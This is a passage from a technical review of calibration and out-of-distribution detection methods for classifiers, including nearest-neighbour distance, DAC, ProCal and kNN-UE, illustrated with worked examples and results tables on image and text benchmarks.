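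The choice of k matters too. With k = 1, a single stray training example makes everything around it look familiar. If k is 1,000 and a class has only 100 training examples, the k-th neighbour has to come from another class, so every member of the class looks far away. Sun and colleagues tried ten values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. The best k is smaller when the reference set is smaller. With a random 1 per cent of the ImageNet training images, it was 10, and the results were almost as good as with the full set. Searching the full set added about 3 milliseconds per image to the network's 7, and searching the small one added no measurable time. Averaging the distances to all k neighbours worked about as well as using only the k-th.

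### Distance as an estimate of density

The distance to the k-th neighbour is also a rough measure of how densely the training data fill the space around an input. If k of the n training vectors lie within a distance r, the estimated density there is

density ≈ k / (n · c · r^(m−1))

where m is the number of dimensions and c is a constant. Only r differs between inputs, so a threshold on distance is also a threshold on estimated density. Sun and colleagues proved that, with a suitable threshold, their rule makes the same decisions as the Bayes-optimal detector would if it worked from this estimate.

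The density estimate can be very crude. In 768 dimensions, increasing the distance by 1 per cent divides the estimated density by about 2,000, so the order of the densities is more useful than their values. The proof also assumes that unfamiliar inputs appear only where familiar ones are rare, and equally often everywhere in that region. If the network maps a restaurant review into the middle of the film reviews, the theorem does not apply.

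In the experiments, the rule had a lower average FPR@95 than either softmax confidence or Mahalanobis distance:

| Training data | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance | k-th neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.7% | 37.9% | 29.2% |
| ImageNet | 67.0% | 87.4% | 54.7% |

The k-th neighbour rule doesn't assume that the representations in each class are normally distributed. Mahalanobis distance works best when they are, but a statistical test on the representations rejected normality.

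The ImageNet average overstates how well the rule did on most of the unfamiliar images. Nearly all of its advantage over softmax came from pictures of textures, where FPR@95 fell from 68.0 per cent with softmax to 10.9 per cent with the rule. FPR@95 rose from 74.0 to 78.2 per cent on photographs of places, and from 55.0 to 59.8 per cent on photographs of plants and animals.

Results were much better after *contrastive training*, which pulls examples of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. FPR@95 on ImageNet fell to 38.5 per cent, compared with 63.2 for Mahalanobis distance on the same network. Contrastive training is nearly the opposite of Papernot and Frosst's objective, which moved different classes closer together in the hidden layers and also helped. The two results may be compatible, because Papernot and Frosst scored inputs by their neighbours' labels. When distance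 is the only signal, compact classes help because they leave more empty space where an unfamiliar input can lie far from the training examples.

Without contrastive training, the rule also worked on ViT, an image network that, like language models, uses the transformer design. Its average FPR@95 on ViT was 38 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for Mahalanobis distance.

### A temperature for each input

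A flag treats a review just below the threshold as safe and one just above it as suspect. *Density-aware calibration*, or DAC, which Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, introduced, instead gives each input its own temperature:

T = w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_L s_L

Here s₁ is the distance to the k-th nearest training example at the first layer used, s₂ is the corresponding distance at the second, and so on. The vectors are normalised, as in Sun and colleagues' rule. The constant w₀ and the layer weights are the same for every input.

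Take the film review with logits (2, 0), and suppose that w₀ is 1 and that DAC uses four layers, each with a weight of 0.5. If the distance is 0.05 at every layer, the distances add up to 0.2:

T = 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.1, so the confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−2/1.1)) = 0.86

If the distance is 1 at every layer, they add up to 4:

T = 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−2/3)) = 0.66

Like ordinary temperature scaling, DAC leaves the predicted label unchanged. But it can change which review an editor checks first, even with two classes. Suppose a second review has logits (1, 0) and a temperature of 1.1. Scaling lowers its confidence from 0.73 to 0.71. The first review's confidence was higher than the second's before scaling, at 0.88, but is lower afterwards.

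Tomani and colleagues fit the constant and the weights on held-out familiar data by minimising the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true labels. They don't allow negative weights, so a larger distance never raises confidence. If all the weights are zero, only the constant remains and DAC reduces to temperature scaling.

DAC is fitted on familiar data, which contain few distant inputs, so it has to extrapolate to the inputs for which it is most needed. Tomani and colleagues found a related problem. When they used more held-out data, calibration improved on clean images but got worse on heavily corrupted ones.

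They tested twelve networks on clean images and on versions with noise, blur, bad weather or digital distortion, at five levels of severity. This table gives the ECE, in per cent, averaged over clean and corrupted images for four of the networks:

| Network | Training data | No scaling | Temperature scaling | DAC, then temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | CIFAR-100 | 34.4 | 11.5 | 6.5 |
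| DenseNet169 | ImageNet | 13.3 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Xception | ImageNet | 30.5 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| ViT | ImageNet | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Adding DAC to temperature scaling lowered the ECE for all twelve networks, by between almost nothing and 44 per cent. On ViT, the network most similar to a language model, DAC only reversed the increase in ECE that temperature scaling had caused. *Ensemble temperature scaling*, a more flexible method, did better on ViT, with an ECE of 3.7 per cent alone and 3.3 per cent with DAC.

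Despite its name, ensemble temperature scaling uses only one model. It mixes that model's probabilities at the fitted temperature with its unscaled probabilities and an even split between the classes. Tomani and colleagues did not compare DAC with deep ensembles, so their results don't show whether DAC can replace training several models.

DAC improved calibration somewhat when it used only distances between logits, and considerably more when it also used distances in the hidden layers. Using every layer was not always better than using a selection, probably because the extra weights led to overfitting.

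DAC had a smaller effect on how well confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. It raised DenseNet169's AUROC from 84.9 to 85.5 per cent when ImageNet was the familiar data and photographs of objects from 200 other classes were the unfamiliar data. Most of the evidence for DAC therefore concerns how accurate the stated confidences are. DenseNet169 took about 37 milliseconds per image with DAC and 34 with ensemble temperature scaling. Hashimoto and colleagues later ran DAC on language tasks to compare it with their own method.

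### Overconfidence in sparse regions

DAC can help only if models are more overconfident far from familiar data than close to it. Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023) checked this on 504 networks trained on ImageNet in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*. They measured each image's average distance to its ten nearest neighbours in held-out data instead of the training set. Then they divided the images into five equal groups by distance and matched images from the closest and farthest groups that had nearly the same confidence.

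The matched groups differed significantly in accuracy for over 80 per cent of the networks, so confidence did not mean the same everywhere. The difference remained significant for 72 per cent under a stricter test that allowed for the number of networks. Predictions were usually less accurate for images in sparse regions. Confidence was also lower there, but not by as much as accuracy. The problem tended to be larger in transformers than in older network designs.

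Overfitting may be part of the cause. In the sparsest regions, accuracy was about 32 percentage points higher on training images than on held-out ones, but in the densest regions the difference was only 0.6 points.

Temperature scaling hardly reduced the problem. With two classes it can't reduce it at all, since it keeps equal confidences equal.

Ordinary calibration measures can miss calibration errors that vary with distance. Suppose a model gives every input a confidence of 0.7, but is right on 50 per cent of inputs in sparse regions and 90 per cent in dense ones. If half the inputs fall in each kind of region, overall accuracy is 70 per cent and the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Xiong and colleagues therefore proposed the *proximity-informed expected calibration error* (PIECE), which bins predictions by distance as well as confidence and is 0.2 for this model.

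Their correction, ProCal, uses a prediction's confidence and distance together to estimate the chance that it is right. If a certain combination of confidence and distance occurs in 8 right and 4 wrong held-out predictions, ProCal gives new predictions with that combination a confidence of 8 / 12 = 0.67. In practice it smooths these counts, because few predictions have exactly the same values. A second version sorts predictions into bins and corrects half of each bin's calibration error. In the example with a confidence of 0.7 everywhere, it would change the confidence to 0.6 in sparse regions and 0.8 in dense ones. DAC assumes that distance should never raise confidence, whereas ProCal learns the relationship from held-out predictions.

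Xiong and colleagues also tested text, using RoBERTa, a language model of the same general type as DeBERTa. They fine-tuned it to sort questions from Yahoo Answers by topic, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another in the dataset MultiNLI. For MultiNLI, the test pairs below come from different kinds of text than the training pairs. All figures are percentages:

| Method | Yahoo ECE | Yahoo PIECE | MultiNLI ECE | MultiNLI PIECE |
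|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 4.56 | 4.73 | 2.47 | 3.54 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.50 | 2.22 | 1.70 | 3.03 |
| Temperature scaling and ProCal | 0.42 | 1.34 | 1.22 | 2.78 |

On Yahoo Answers, temperature scaling almost eliminated the ECE but left a PIECE of 2.22 per cent, much of which ProCal removed. This suggests that sparse regions are a problem for text classifiers too.

The MultiNLI figures are harder to interpret because PIECE splits the predictions into 150 bins. With 10,000 test examples, each bin would hold about 67, and a perfectly calibrated bin with 90 per cent accuracy would typically be off by about 3 points by chance alone. ProCal also did not always help, and after isotonic regression, another calibration method, it raised the MultiNLI ECE from 0.88 to 1.43 per cent.

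### How distance ranks on text

Most of this evidence comes from images, and *AP-OOD* (2026) still describes out-of-distribution detection for text as underexplored. Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison for text classifiers in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on several datasets and ran eight detection methods on 20 combinations of familiar and unfamiliar text. Sun and colleagues' rule ranked first on 11 of these and second on the other 9.

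Its main rival was *ViM*, which combines the representation with the logits. Another method, the *energy score*, uses the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. These are some of the AUROCs, in per cent:

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Softmax | Energy | k-th neighbour | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | Headlines on other topics | 74.2 | 77.6 | 80.1 | 79.9 |
| News headlines | Tweets | 74.8 | 84.8 | 92.9 | 89.2 |
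| News headlines | Random words from the same headlines | 59.0 | 60.1 | 67.6 | 60.7 |
| Posts about politics | Posts about sports | 91.4 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| IMDb film reviews | Yelp reviews | 76.0 | 74.9 | 97.5 | 98.4 |
| Short film-review sentences | Yelp reviews | 75.7 | 75.0 | 87.8 | 80.1 |

Yelp reviews cover restaurants and other businesses, so the fifth row resembles the case of a film-review classifier given a restaurant review. Distance flags most of these reviews as unfamiliar, while softmax confidence often fails to. The classifier may still label many of them correctly, so a high AUROC here doesn't mean that distance detects errors.

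The results on random words show a limit of the representation. A person would see at once that a headline of random words is nonsense, but even the best method had an AUROC of only 67.6 per cent. Baran and colleagues suggest that the classifier still treats text largely as an unordered bag of words. Their benchmark covers only one language model and uses each method's recommended settings without tuning them for text.

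*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects to the whole approach. It argues that a model trained only to tell familiar classes apart is the wrong tool for detecting inputs from somewhere else. The Yelp results show that such a model can do this well, but the objection is a good reason not to expect the same everywhere.

Newer text benchmarks mostly use general-purpose representations from language models, without fine-tuning a classifier. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) used representations from models such as BERT, LLaMA-3 and Mistral to compare ways of finding anomalous texts. Deep-learning detectors had no advantage over simple ones such as nearest-neighbour distance, and results depended heavily on the quality of the representation.

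*TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combined eight representation models with eight detectors, and nearest-neighbour methods were among the most robust at their default settings. Many combinations had an AUROC above 80 per cent on spam, but few exceeded 60 per cent on hate speech and offensive language. With its best representation, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 95 per cent on false news about COVID, 64 per cent on hate speech and 56 per cent on offensive tweets.

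A method can also have a good AUROC and still perform poorly at a practical threshold. *Trust The Typical* (2026) tested nearest-neighbour distance, Mahalanobis distance and the energy score as ways to detect harmful text. Nearest-neighbour distance had a reasonable AUROC on toxic language, but all three methods had an FPR@95 above 80 per cent.

Cao and colleagues' plots of the representations suggest why harmful language is so difficult. Spam formed compact, separate clusters, while hateful and offensive posts were scattered among ordinary ones, at unremarkable distances from their nearest neighbours.

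## Scaling confidence by distance and neighbours' labels: kNN-UE

When a hateful post lies close to both hateful and ordinary training examples, their labels might warn of an error that distance can't reveal. *kNN-UE* (k-nearest-neighbour uncertainty estimation), published in the 2025 proceedings of the NAACL conference, lowers a model's confidence when the nearest training examples are far away or when their labels differ from the predicted one. Hashimoto and colleagues compared it with softmax confidence, temperature scaling, MC dropout and density-aware calibration (DAC) on three language tasks, which makes theirs the most direct test of neighbour-based warnings on text.

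### One multiplier for all the logits

kNN-UE multiplies every logit by the same number W before the softmax:

W = (α / K) × Σ exp(−d_k / τ) + λ × (S / K + b)

Here K is the number of neighbours, d_k is the distance to the k-th one, and S is the number of neighbours whose label matches the prediction, so S / K is the label agreement. The part before the plus sign is the *distance term*, and the rest is the *label term*.

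The value of exp(−d / τ) is 1 for a neighbour at distance zero and shrinks towards 0 as the distance grows. The parameter τ sets the scale for distance, with the value falling to 0.37 at a distance of τ. The weights α and λ set how much distance and labels count, and b shifts the label term up or down. Hashimoto and colleagues fit all four parameters on held-out data by minimising the cross-entropy, which is also how an ordinary temperature is fitted. W is the reciprocal of a temperature, so multiplying the logits by 0.5 is the same as dividing them by 2. Like DAC, kNN-UE gives each input its own temperature.

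Take the film review with logits (2, 0) and a softmax confidence of 0.88. Suppose that K = 3, α = 0.5, τ = 1, λ = 0.5 and b = 0.1, and that the three nearest training reviews are 0.5, 1 and 1.5 away. If all three are positive, like the prediction:

distance term = (0.5 / 3) × (0.61 + 0.37 + 0.22) = 0.20

label term = 0.5 × (3/3 + 0.1) = 0.55

W = 0.75, so the logits become (1.5, 0) and the confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)) = 0.82

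If all three neighbours are negative, the label term is only 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Then W is 0.25 and the confidence falls to 0.62. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Distances to the neighbours | 3 agree | 2 agree | 1 agrees | None agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1 and 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

The confidence in the lower left cell drops too little, from 0.82 to 0.75, even though the neighbours are several times farther away. The formula adds the two terms, so a large distance can remove the distance term but leaves the label term unchanged. When all neighbours agree, W never falls below 0.55, however far away the review is. Under DAC, the temperature keeps growing with distance, so the confidence eventually approaches 0.5.

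Hashimoto and colleagues want a prediction to be considered reliable only when its neighbours are close and share its label. Multiplying the two terms would serve that aim better, since a distance term close to zero would lower the confidence to 0.5 whatever the labels were. How much this matters in practice depends on the fitted values of α and λ, and distance dominates if α is much larger. But held-out film reviews include few distant texts, so they provide little information about how far the confidence should fall on a restaurant review.

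The method also doesn't always preserve the predicted label. Hashimoto and colleagues say it preserves accuracy because W is the same for every class, but this is true only while W is positive, and they allow b to be negative. With b = −0.5 and the other parameters as before, a distant review with no agreeing neighbours has W = 0.00 + 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.25. Its logits become (−0.5, 0), and the label flips from positive to negative. With two classes the new label at least matches the neighbours, but with more classes a negative W would choose the class with the lowest logit, which makes no sense. Restricting b to zero or above prevents this.

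### Calibration on reviews and sentence pairs

Hashimoto and colleagues used the base-size versions of DeBERTa-v3 and the multilingual mDeBERTa-v3. They trained five times for each experiment and report averages. For kNN-UE they searched for 32 neighbours by exact Euclidean distance, using only the last layer's representations, while for DAC they used every layer. They did not include deep ensembles in the comparison.

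For sentiment, they trained on IMDb film reviews and tested on IMDb and on Yelp restaurant reviews. This table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) and the largest gap in any bin (MCE), both in per cent:

| Method | IMDb ECE | IMDb MCE | Yelp ECE | Yelp MCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 4.42 | 24.06 | 4.69 | 21.02 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.10 | 20.43 | 5.10 | 19.70 |
| MC dropout | 4.28 | 23.74 | 4.33 | 20.17 |
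| DAC | 1.51 | 14.17 | 2.35 | 6.44 |
| kNN-UE, distance term only | 1.33 | 13.13 | 2.23 | 6.33 |
| kNN-UE | 0.95 | 9.02 | 1.45 | 4.17 |

kNN-UE has the lowest error in every column, and it keeps most of its advantage on restaurant reviews. The labels contribute less than one might expect. On IMDb, the distance term alone accounts for about nine tenths of the reduction in ECE. Hashimoto and colleagues suspect that DAC did worse because it has a weight to fit for every layer.

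Some of the reduction may have little to do with distance either. If τ is very large, exp(−d / τ) is close to 1 for every neighbour, and the distance-only version becomes ordinary temperature scaling with T = 1 / α, so any difference between the two methods should come from the distances. Yet temperature scaling hardly changed the ECE on IMDb. This is odd because some temperature always makes the average confidence equal to the accuracy, and on a two-class task this usually removes most of the calibration error. Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut the ECE by more than two thirds on their film-review sentences. If the temperature was poorly fitted in the comparison with kNN-UE, the advantage of kNN-UE looks larger than it is.

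Two other methods in the comparison make this more plausible. *Label smoothing* trains the model towards a probability slightly below 1 for the true label and uses no neighbours. Its ECE was 1.88 per cent on IMDb and 2.53 per cent on Yelp. *Density Softmax* multiplies the logits by an estimate of how dense the training data are around the input, much as the distance term does, but has no counterpart to the fitted α and τ. Its ECE on IMDb was 4.23 per cent, barely better than plain softmax. So a well-chosen overall scale seems to matter a good deal, and using density without one seems to improve calibration very little.

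For the second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, Hashimoto and colleagues trained on MultiNLI and tested on MultiNLI and SNLI. Plain softmax had an ECE of 8.36 per cent on MultiNLI and 9.77 on SNLI, and MC dropout had 8.13 on MultiNLI. Temperature scaling worked well this time, reducing the softmax figures to 2.73 and 3.92. kNN-UE gave the best results, especially with the label term, but temperature scaling had already removed about two thirds of the softmax error on MultiNLI. With temperature scaling, the ECE on MultiNLI varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.86, so a single run could do considerably better or worse than the 2.73 average.

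### Ranking the errors

An editor who can check only a hundred reviews cares more about the order of the scores, and there the gains are smaller:

| Method | IMDb AUROC (%) | IMDb E-AURC | Yelp AUROC (%) | Yelp E-AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 98.35 | 10.60 | 98.15 | 11.84 |
| Temperature scaling | 98.45 | 11.36 | 98.20 | 12.91 |
| MC dropout | 98.57 | 9.17 | 98.28 | 10.01 |
| DAC | 98.36 | 12.72 | 97.86 | 14.26 |
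| kNN-UE, distance term only | 98.65 | 9.36 | 98.27 | 10.97 |
| kNN-UE | 98.64 | 7.97 | 98.23 | 9.92 |

On IMDb, kNN-UE's AUROC is 0.29 points higher than softmax's. Softmax and temperature scaling differ by 0.10 points, which the temperature can't have caused. The methods' results therefore seem to come from separately trained models, and training alone can change AUROC by 0.10 points.

Hashimoto and colleagues don't define this AUROC, but it probably measures how well the probability of "positive" separates positive reviews from negative ones, rather than how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones. If it measured the latter and 5 per cent of the predictions were wrong, which is typical for such models on IMDb, an AUROC of 98.35 would limit the E-AURC to about 7, even if every misplaced error had the highest possible confidence. The E-AURC in the table is 10.60. If the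 AUROC does describe the separation of positive and negative reviews, it is mainly a measure of the classifier, and E-AURC would be the better guide to finding errors.

Even when AUROC does measure how well confidence ranks errors, it is hard to compare across separately trained models. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that each model makes its own mistakes, so each AUROC is computed from a different split of right and wrong predictions. In the calibration example, seven of the ten invented predictions were right and three were wrong, giving an AUROC of 17/21 = 0.81. If a second model had the same confidences but also got the prediction at 0.58 wrong, there would be six right and four wrong predictions. Of the 24 pairs of a right and a wrong prediction, 22 would be in the correct order, so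 AUROC would rise to 0.92. It would rise only because the second model made an extra mistake where its confidence was already low.

*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) defends AUROC against examples of this kind by arguing that a real model with different predictions would also have different confidences. In its tests of 523 ImageNet classifiers, AUROC had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.03), and the model with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy. This is good evidence that AUROC doesn't systematically favour inaccurate models, but it doesn't show that a gap of 0.29 points between two particular models is meaningful.

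MC dropout has the same problem even without retraining. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) notes that averaging over many passes can change the predicted labels, and therefore the set of errors to rank. E-AURC does not fully solve this, because it still depends on the classifier's accuracy, according to *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024).

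kNN-UE would allow a cleaner test. As long as W is positive, it leaves every label alone, so softmax confidence and kNN-UE applied to one trained model have exactly the same errors to rank. Any difference in AUROC or E-AURC would then come from the scores.

With these reservations, kNN-UE improves E-AURC on IMDb. E-AURC falls from 10.60 to 9.36 with distance alone and to 7.97 when labels are added, so the labels account for about half of the improvement, a larger share than for ECE. The advantage of kNN-UE over the existing methods here is statistically significant. On Yelp, its E-AURC is practically the same as that of MC dropout (9.92 against 10.01).

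E-AURC can improve while AUROC barely changes, because it penalises highly confident errors more heavily. Suppose a model labels 10,000 reviews and one of its errors has the tenth-highest confidence. Moving that error to rank 1,000 reduces its penalty by about a tenth in AUROC but by two thirds in AURC. This difference matters to an editor who trusts the model's most confident labels without checking them.

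One misclassified film review shows the effect of the label term. The reviewer finds the film "not bad" if you don't expect historical facts, but complains about the fight scenes. The correct label is negative, and the model predicted positive with a softmax confidence of 0.76. Scaling by distance lowered this to 0.71. Only 11 of the 32 neighbours were labelled positive, so adding the label term lowered it further, to 0.60. A majority vote among the neighbours would have chosen the correct label, but kNN-UE uses their labels only to adjust the confidence.

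*To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) found the opposite pattern for HUQ-MD, a score that combines Mahalanobis distance with softmax confidence. On text classifiers in several languages, HUQ-MD was consistently good at separating right predictions from wrong ones and at selective prediction, but its calibration was much weaker. The contrast may arise because kNN-UE is fitted by minimising cross-entropy, which pushes its output towards accurate probabilities, a different aim from ranking predictions by how likely they are to be wrong.

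### Telling restaurant reviews from film reviews

Hashimoto and colleagues also used the scaled confidence for out-of-distribution detection, treating low confidence as a sign that a review came from Yelp and not from IMDb. kNN-UE did better than the other methods in their comparison, but its AUROC was only about 71 per cent. In the benchmark by Baran and colleagues, the distance to the k-th neighbour had an AUROC of 97.5 per cent on the same pair of sources. That benchmark used a different language model, RoBERTa, but the gap is large. AUROCs for this task can in principle be compared fairly across models because, as Ashukha and colleagues observe, every model has to sort the same inputs into the same two groups.

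The main reason is probably that kNN-UE starts from the logits. A glowing restaurant review might have logits (6, 0) and three positive neighbours at distances of 5, 6 and 7. With the parameters from the worked example, W is 0.55 and the confidence is 0.96. The film review, with close neighbours all agreeing, had a confidence of 0.82. Sorting by confidence would therefore put the restaurant review among the familiar texts, ahead of the film review, even though the restaurant review's neighbours are much farther away.

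A good confidence score can have a low AUROC for telling familiar texts from unfamiliar ones. If the classifier labels restaurant reviews as accurately as film reviews, an ideal estimate of its chance of being right would be equally high for both, and the AUROC for telling them apart could be as low as 50 per cent. An engineer who wants to know whether a text is unfamiliar is therefore better off using the distance itself, before it goes into the formula.

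### Names in news and telephone calls

The third task was *named entity recognition*, which means finding the names of people, places, organisations and the like in a text. The model labels every word. In "New York", it labels "New" as the start of a place name and "York" as its continuation. The OntoNotes dataset has 37 labels, including one for words outside any name. The confidence for a whole name is the product of the confidences of its parts, so three parts at 0.9 each give 0.73.

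Hashimoto and colleagues trained on broadcast news and tested on broadcast news, newswire articles and telephone conversations. The ECE, in per cent, was:

| Method | Broadcast news | Newswire | Telephone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 7.79 | 17.05 | 21.20 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.34 | 12.76 | 19.69 |
| MC dropout | 6.76 | 15.27 | 21.93 |
| DAC | 1.62 | 7.91 | 14.42 |
| kNN-UE, distance term only | 3.37 | 8.78 | 14.61 |
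| kNN-UE | 1.78 | 7.50 | 14.15 |

On broadcast news, kNN-UE and DAC both remove more than three quarters of the softmax error, and the difference between them is too small to matter. On telephone speech, all three neighbour-based methods still have an ECE of about 14 per cent, so a system with an average confidence of 80 per cent might be right only 66 per cent of the time. This is a serious limitation, because telephone speech is the kind of unfamiliar input on which distance is supposed to help most. The methods lower confidence there, but not nearly enough. Parameters fitted on broadcast news apparently don't carry over to telephone speech.

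The labels improve calibration on all three sources but make the ranking of errors worse:

| Method | Broadcast news E-AURC | Newswire E-AURC | Telephone E-AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 21.90 | 81.49 | 76.05 |
| Temperature scaling | 19.63 | 72.90 | 71.87 |
| DAC | 21.47 | 75.24 | 80.72 |
| kNN-UE, distance term only | 17.63 | 70.10 | 65.41 |
| kNN-UE | 20.14 | 74.27 | 71.81 |

Only the gap on broadcast news, 17.6 against 20.1, is large compared with the variation between runs, but the other two gaps are in the same direction. With the label term included, kNN-UE ranks errors no better than temperature scaling.

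The likely cause is the imbalance among the 37 labels. Most words in a news text are outside any name, and some kinds of name are rare. If only ten training words carry a label, a correct prediction of that label can have at most 10 of 32 neighbours in agreement, or 31 per cent. A word that the model wrongly places outside any name may have all 32 neighbours in agreement. Label agreement then partly measures how common the label is. This can't happen on IMDb, which has two large classes.

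A smaller K should reduce the problem, since a class with only ten examples can still fill a neighbourhood of eight. Hashimoto and colleagues tried values from 8 to 128, and smaller ones tended to give better results, most noticeably on names. An engineer with many rare classes could also compare the agreement among neighbours' labels with what is normal for each class, as Raghuram and colleagues did with label counts in their detector of unusual inputs.

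### The cost of the search

For whole reviews or sentence pairs, the search costs very little. The model has to process each text anyway, and kNN-UE adds one lookup. Storing 25,000 film reviews as vectors of 768 four-byte numbers takes about 77 megabytes. For names, the search has to run for every word:

| Method | Time on SNLI (seconds) | Time on newswire names (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 21.6 | 5.8 |
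| MC dropout | 396.9 | 102.0 |
| DAC | 2,346.6 | 326.0 |
| kNN-UE | 23.1 | 10.5 |

kNN-UE takes 7 per cent longer than softmax on SNLI and nearly twice as long on names, and it is much faster than MC dropout on both. The 39 minutes for DAC need some caution. One search adds about 1.5 seconds on SNLI, so searching at each of the model's 12 layers should add about 18 seconds. The rest probably comes from the implementation, especially as Tomani and colleagues measured only a small slowdown for DAC on images.

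Looking up neighbours for every word slows a model seriously when the reference set is large. *Nearest-neighbour language models* predict the next word of a text partly by looking up similar contexts in the training data, and they store a vector for every training token. In *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021) used a Wikipedia collection of 103 million tokens, whose vectors took up 200 gigabytes. Even with an approximate search, the lookups reduced the speed from 3,847 tokens per second to 277. Lowering the number of neighbours, K, from 1,024 to as few as 8 saved no time.

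Skipping half the lookups doubled the speed, with almost no loss in prediction quality. A small network decided which lookups to skip, based partly on the model's own confidence. That shortcut would be risky for uncertainty estimation, because skipping the lookup whenever the model is confident would miss the confident errors that the neighbours might have revealed.

Hashimoto and colleagues instead made each lookup cheaper, in three ways:

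- *Product quantization* cuts each vector of 768 numbers into 32 pieces of 24 numbers and replaces each piece with the number of the most similar piece in a short list. This shrank the broadcast-news reference set from 636 to 10 megabytes.
- Clustering sorts the stored vectors into 100 groups, and the search covers only the 32 groups closest to the new vector.
- *Principal component analysis* (PCA) compresses the vectors from 768 numbers to 128, keeping the directions in which they vary most.

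They measured how many of the true nearest neighbours each search still found, along with the quality of the resulting scores on broadcast news:

| Search | True neighbours found | ECE (%) | E-AURC | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (softmax) | – | 7.79 | 21.90 | 2.49 |
| Exact | 100% | 1.78 | 20.14 | 4.99 |
| PCA | 44% | 1.80 | 20.13 | 3.41 |
| Quantization | 21% | 1.96 | 20.23 | 3.32 |
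| Quantization and clustering | 19% | 1.92 | 20.13 | 3.31 |
| All three | 0.02% | 2.14 | 20.12 | 2.87 |

PCA alone removes most of the extra time and barely reduces quality. With all three combined, kNN-UE is nearly as fast as softmax, and the ECE rises only slightly, to 2.14 per cent. On newswire, the combination worsens calibration somewhat more, raising the largest gap in any bin from 17 to 24 per cent.

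But the combined search finds only 0.02 per cent of the true neighbours, which is hardly better than chance. At 636 megabytes, the reference set holds roughly 207,000 vectors, so picking 32 at random would find about 0.015 per cent. Even so, the combined search keeps most of the improvement in calibration. Computing the exact distances to the examples it returned raised the ECE to 2.35 per cent and made the run take more than five times as long.

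The exact neighbours may not matter as long as the search returns words of a similar kind. Broadcast news contains thousands of nearly interchangeable words that aren't part of a name, and any 32 of them would give about the same distances and labels. Much of the gain may instead come from the four fitted parameters, which correct the model's general overconfidence whichever examples the search returns. The weak temperature-scaling results on IMDb are another reason to suspect this.

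Nearest-neighbour language models show a similar effect. In *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023), Xu, Alon and Neubig measured *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. It was 21.75 without lookups, 19.74 with exact neighbours and 19.17 with approximate ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that approximate search did better because it prevents overfitting, since the lookups use the model's training data. They also recovered about 55 per cent of the gain without lookups by adding a second trained output layer.

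To help separate the two explanations, one could replace kNN-UE's 32 neighbours with 32 randomly chosen training examples as a control, refit the four parameters, and see how much of the improvement remains.

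## Distance scores against ensembles and repeated sampling

Hashimoto and colleagues did not compare kNN-UE with deep ensembles, but other researchers have tested distance scores and ensembles on the same text tasks. Most of their distance scores measure Mahalanobis distance to a fitted centre instead of looking up neighbours.

### Finding errors with class centres

*Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) used Mahalanobis distance to detect unfamiliar texts. Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection*, used it to find errors, which is harder. They fine-tuned two language models, ELECTRA and DeBERTa, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, whether a film-review sentence is positive, and whether a sentence is grammatical, and to find names in news.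 For the film-review and name-finding tasks, they used only a tenth of the training data to imitate a project with few labeled examples.

The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class centre, with one spread matrix Σ shared by all classes. It ignores the predicted label, but it can still reveal errors, because a text halfway between two well-separated classes is far from both centres. If the centres are 10 standard deviations apart, the midpoint is 5 from each and stands out, but if they are only 2 apart, it is 1 from each and looks ordinary.

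Vazhentsev and colleagues also tried *spectral normalisation* in the classification layer, dividing its weight matrix at every training step by the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. They hoped this would make distances between representations better reflect differences between texts. Mahalanobis distance doesn't change when all vectors shrink by the same factor, so any benefit must come from how the constraint changes training. The mathematical guarantee behind the technique doesn't cover a transformer's attention layers.

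The table compares the two distance scores with MC dropout (20 passes) and an ensemble of five models. It gives the area under the risk-coverage curve for ELECTRA, averaged over six runs. Lower values are better. The scale differs from that of AURC, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Paraphrases | Sentiment | Grammar | Names (per word) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 22.3 | 17.9 | 49.5 | 6.1 |
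| MC dropout | 14.4 | 14.0 | 43.0 | 6.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 13.0 | 12.1 | 43.7 | 4.2 |
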